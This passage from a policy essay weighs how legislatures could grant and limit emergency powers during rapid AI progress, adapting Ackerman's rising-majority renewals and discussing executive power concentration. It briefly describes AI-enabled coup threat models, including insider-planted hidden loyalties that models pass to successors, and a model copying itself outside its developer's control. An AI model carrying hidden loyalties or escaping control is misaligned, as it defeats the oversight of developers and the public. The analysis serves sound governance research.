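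The premise about public opinion is weaker. Public opinion did little to protect Japanese Americans in 1942, and it does little to protect innocent detainees in El Salvador, because most voters supported the measures. It can also work slowly, as in Hungary, where voters removed Viktor Orbán in 2026 after he had been in office for 16 years. Public opinion restrains a leader best when a majority is suffering and knows why. In an AI emergency, much of the evidence would be secret, and the approval that leaders gain early in a crisis could last through years' worth of technical progress.

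### Options that could disappear while governments wait

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a reason for haste specific to AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. He asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. His proposed regime would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and let rival states inspect one another.

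That regime depends on a difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Officials could plausibly watch every site large enough for training, but not every office able to run a copy. They also could not prove to a rival that they had deleted a dangerous model, because training leaves copies on many chips and the largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage.

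The sites they would have to watch are also getting smaller. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training time stays the same, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the lower rate and about 28 at the higher one.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could defeat the regime and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

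| How hard to reverse | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods, release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Untracked chips, society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | Lobbying power of AI companies, refusal of inspections |

Nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends acting early.

His argument assumes that delay can do permanent harm while acting too early does little. The history of encryption supports the claim about delay, at least for software. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. A free program called PGP appeared in 1991 and spread abroad anyway, and by 2000 officials had relaxed most of the controls.

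The downside of acting early depends on which measures a government takes. Barnett proposes that governments track AI chips, limit the spread of chip-making equipment, fund better monitoring technology, require companies to report dangerous capabilities and talk to China. These steps have fairly small downsides, and a legislature could pass most of them in an ordinary session. Rule by emergency decree is much harder to undo, as the ratchet thesis predicts and the 47-year-old Iran emergency illustrates. *The Closing Window* therefore supports legislating soon but does little to justify crisis government.

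If legislators do nothing, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, a president may one day have to choose between stretching the law and losing the option for good, and each year without a statute makes that choice more likely.

### A threat that may never recede

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues against giving presidents more latitude. He describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the White House, and thinks today's systems, or those of the next few years, would be enough for all five.

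| Mechanism | What has limited presidents so far | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Crises ended | Constant AI threats could justify permanent powers |
| Perfect enforcement | Officials could not pursue every offence | Software could find every visa overstay and start a case |
| Information dominance | Propaganda took staff and money | The government could send each voter a tailored message at almost no cost |
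| The national security "double black box" | Operations were slow enough for others to question | Secret systems that nobody can fully explain could act in minutes |
| Unitary control | One person could not supervise nearly three million employees | A model trained on the president's statements could check every memo against them |

To illustrate emergency powers, Rozenshtein imagines a foreign government using AI to attack the power grid. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA and the Defense Production Act, and AI starts to monitor all network traffic. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues and can be used in the next emergency. Such emergencies may keep recurring, because AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

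He adds that the president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. Human analysts provide some check because they disagree with one another, resign and talk to Congress. The president's officials would choose the threat-assessment system, adjust it and supply it with secret data. If it estimated a 90 percent chance of attack, a judge who deferred to the president would in effect be deferring to software that no outsider had tested. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring a second assessment from a body outside the president's control that uses a different developer's model.

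Rozenshtein relies on the premise that emergencies used to be limited because crises passed. This is only partly true, since many legal emergencies have outlived their causes. But public tolerance of harsh wartime measures such as price controls did end, partly because the wars visibly ended, and a permanent AI threat would have no such ending.

He also expects courts to defer almost automatically when a president cites national security. He said this in October 2025, four months before the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs. That ruling shows that judges will still limit emergency statutes, but the D.C. Circuit's September 2026 decision for the Pentagon fits his prediction.

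Information dominance weakens the case for executive speed more than the other four mechanisms do. Posner and Vermeule accept weak legal checks because they trust public opinion to restrain the executive. If the executive could use AI to shape what people believe about a crisis, public opinion would restrain it less while legal checks were also weak.

### When a leader needs fewer people

Even a president who has misled the public still needs people to carry out orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), ask what would happen if that stopped being true. Anyone who wanted to seize power used to need soldiers, police and officials to go along. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove that need:

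- A head of state replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
- Someone inside a developer gives models a hidden loyalty. If those models help to build their successors, they may pass it on.
- A small group has sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

An intelligence explosion would make sole access to advanced AI more dangerous. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. Chan and colleagues write that checks work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

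AI has already begun to replace some human labour in government. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, can now do work that used to take 2,000. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that replacing officials also removes potential whistleblowers. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Officials will build AI systems to keep secrets, so a president might assign the most controversial work to AI.

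Ordinary people's refusal to cooperate has been a real check against sudden and obviously illegal seizures of power. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, civil servants would not take their orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In Seoul in 2024, some soldiers hesitated while lawmakers voted to lift martial law. Refusal has worked less well against executive aggrandizement, in which leaders expand their power by legal means. Turkish officials, for example, carried out more than 125,000 dismissals by decree. AI would therefore weaken a check that works against coups but already offers little protection against slower abuse.

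An emergency order that took a dangerous frontier model from the public and gave it to the president alone would create the sole access that Davidson and his co-authors fear, even if restricting the model to the government seemed safest. An emergency law could instead require that Congress's auditors, and perhaps an allied government, have the same access as the executive.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

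*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004), written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, sets out a way for governments to act quickly in an emergency without letting emergency powers last. Ackerman argues that a government has to calm the public and prevent a second attack, and that if the law makes this impossible, politicians will ignore the law and voters will approve.

Under Ackerman's plan, the president may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session and for up to two if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a majority votes to continue it for two or three months. Later renewals last two months each and require 60 percent, then 70, then 80 for every renewal after that. Ackerman calls this the supermajoritarian escalator. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he wrote that he had no stake in the particular details.

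He expects the rising majorities to affect behaviour from the first day. A president who will need the opposition's votes in four months has a reason to avoid abuses now. Legislators who voted for the emergency can later vote against it without looking weak. A governing party would also find it harder to campaign as the nation's only protector if its rivals had consented to extending the emergency.

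The opposition would get information as well as votes. Its members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and propose three candidates for each chair, from whom the majority would pick one. Without this oversight, a president who needed more votes each time would have more reason to hide mistakes.

Under present US law, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, whereas at Ackerman's 80 percent stage, 21 senators or 88 representatives could end one. A minority that large has existed even when the country was frightened. In the Congress that passed the PATRIOT Act, 115 representatives sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80 percent of the votes it scored.

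Other constitutional lawyers attacked the idea of a separate law for emergencies. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) distrusted all talk of setting the Constitution aside in a crisis. In *The Priority of Morality*, Cole (2004) objected to detaining people without evidence against them, which Ackerman's plan would allow for short periods. That objection has less force against an order to take a model offline, because a company can recover lost revenue more easily than a prisoner can recover lost months. It applies fully to any AI emergency law that lets officials detain researchers.

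Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment had no chance in the United States and proposed an ordinary statute. But a later majority in Congress could, with the president's signature, amend that statute or grant the same powers in a new law, though it would have to do so openly.

### The timetable at ten times the speed

Ackerman chose his terms for terrorism. At tenfold speed, each would contain far more change.

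| Stage | Votes needed | Length | Progress at the old pace | Total by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | None | 2 weeks | About 5 months | About 5 months |
| First renewal | More than 50% | 2 months | 20 months | About 2 years |
| Second renewal | 60% | 2 months | 20 months | Nearly 4 years |
| Third renewal | 70% | 2 months | 20 months | About 5.5 years |
| Each later renewal | 80% | 2 months | 20 months | 20 months more each time |

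The 80 percent rule would take effect six and a half months after the declaration. By then, AI would have made about five and a half years of progress, and legislators might be voting on powers over a model that had been obsolete for most of those months.

One response is to divide every term by ten. The president would then have about 34 hours alone, each renewal would last six days, and Congress would need 80 percent by about the twentieth day. That would keep the amount of technical change in each term constant, but it would defeat the purpose of the rising majorities. However fast AI progresses, fear takes weeks to fade, and journalists and auditors need weeks to investigate. On day 20 many legislators would still be frightened and few would know much, so they might approve the renewal with little scrutiny. Or 21 senators might end a measure that was still needed.

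It would be better to separate how often Congress reviews the powers from how quickly the required majority rises. The president might act alone for three days if Congress could meet. Congress would then vote every two weeks. As Ackerman proposed, a simple majority would be enough for the first two months, and the threshold would rise every two months after that. Two weeks would still contain about five months' worth of progress, so Congress would also need the event-triggered reports suggested earlier. These numbers could be adjusted, as could Ackerman's.

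A legislature could keep this up only if it prepared beforehand. It would need:

- a standing committee, led by the opposition, whose members and staff already have security clearances;
- the independent testers discussed earlier, already in place;
- a rule for voting when members cannot meet, such as Germany's joint committee of both chambers, which can stand in for parliament in wartime;
- AI tools that the executive does not supply.

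The last item follows from the worry about who judges emergencies. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help Congress draft and negotiate laws faster, and whether government systems could send automatic updates to congressional committees. Such tools would make votes every two weeks more realistic. But if the president's own agencies supplied them, Congress would depend on the executive branch for the software it used to oversee that branch.

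The rising majorities are also designed for a danger that recedes. Ackerman admits that if attacks came too often, no legal structure would protect civil liberties. During an intelligence explosion the danger might grow each month, and a small minority could end the emergency powers when they were most needed. But a danger that lasts that long should be handled through ordinary legislation, and the approaching 70 or 80 percent vote would give both parties a reason to write it.

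### Three ways to write the powers

A legislature has three main options for AI emergencies. It can grant specific powers in advance and tie them to narrow triggers, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. It can grant broad powers with fast review, as Ackerman suggests. Or it can do nothing and leave officials to rely on existing statutes.

| Design | Speed | Risk of abuse | Ease of ending |
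|---|---|---|---|
| Specific powers with narrow triggers | Hours if the trigger fits, useless if it does not | Lowest, though officials may exaggerate to meet the trigger | Easiest, because the law can set an exit test alongside the trigger |
| Broad powers with fast review | Hours for almost any danger | Higher, because reviewers depend on the executive's evidence | Good if the powers lapse without a vote, poor if opponents need a vote to end them |
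| Existing statutes | Hours if officials can stretch some law to fit | Highest, because nobody designed the safeguards for this use | Unpredictable |

In a crisis, governments usually rely on existing statutes. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. In 2008 the Federal Reserve stretched a 1932 lending provision to rescue AIG. The export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 followed the same pattern. When the Fed rescued Bear Stearns, former Fed chairman Paul Volcker said that the Fed had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". Philip Wallach quotes him in Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* and calls this way of governing "adhocracy". Wallach considers it understandable in the first weeks of a crisis but harder to excuse once officials have had time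 to set out principles.

Improvisation has some advantages. According to *Crisis Lawyering* in The New Rambler, Wallach observes that it hardly led to the rise of a strongman after 2008. Old statutes also contain limits, which is why the tariffs were struck down. But rapid AI progress makes improvisation a worse option, because a law that is ten years old when progress accelerates would soon be decades behind the technology. Scheuerman made a similar point about economic crises, in which administrators also act too late because they depend on outdated laws.

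An automatic end date is a better safeguard on broad powers than careful wording. Congress narrowed the wording of the 2001 authorisation to use force but set no end date, and Rozenshtein notes that presidents were still using it for military operations on several continents more than two decades later. The 2008 rescue law gave the Treasury more discretion, but the Treasury's authority to make new commitments ended after two years because the law set a date.

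Narrow triggers for emergency powers fail when the crisis does not match them. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has strict conditions, and ministers avoided using it during COVID-19. A trigger based on computing power would also go out of date as training methods improved. It would be safer to base the trigger on an event, such as independent testers finding a model copying itself outside its developer's control.

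The best arrangement would combine narrow triggers for the dangers that experts can already describe with a small general power for the rest. Under the general power, the president could stop a specific activity for three days, and the order would lapse unless Congress voted to extend it. An intelligence explosion would justify letting the executive act first to that extent, but not months of rule without a vote, because a legislature can vote within days even if AI progress is ten times faster. Bjørnskov and Voigt's study of disasters also suggests that wide executive discretion does not necessarily save lives.

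This plan needs legislators to act before a crisis, and Posner and Vermeule think legislators seldom do. They allow an exception when public anger at the executive is unusually high, as it was after Watergate, when Congress passed the National Emergencies Act. But they add that later Congresses lacked the will to enforce such laws. An AI emergency law should therefore make expiry the default, so that the powers end even if a future Congress does not act.
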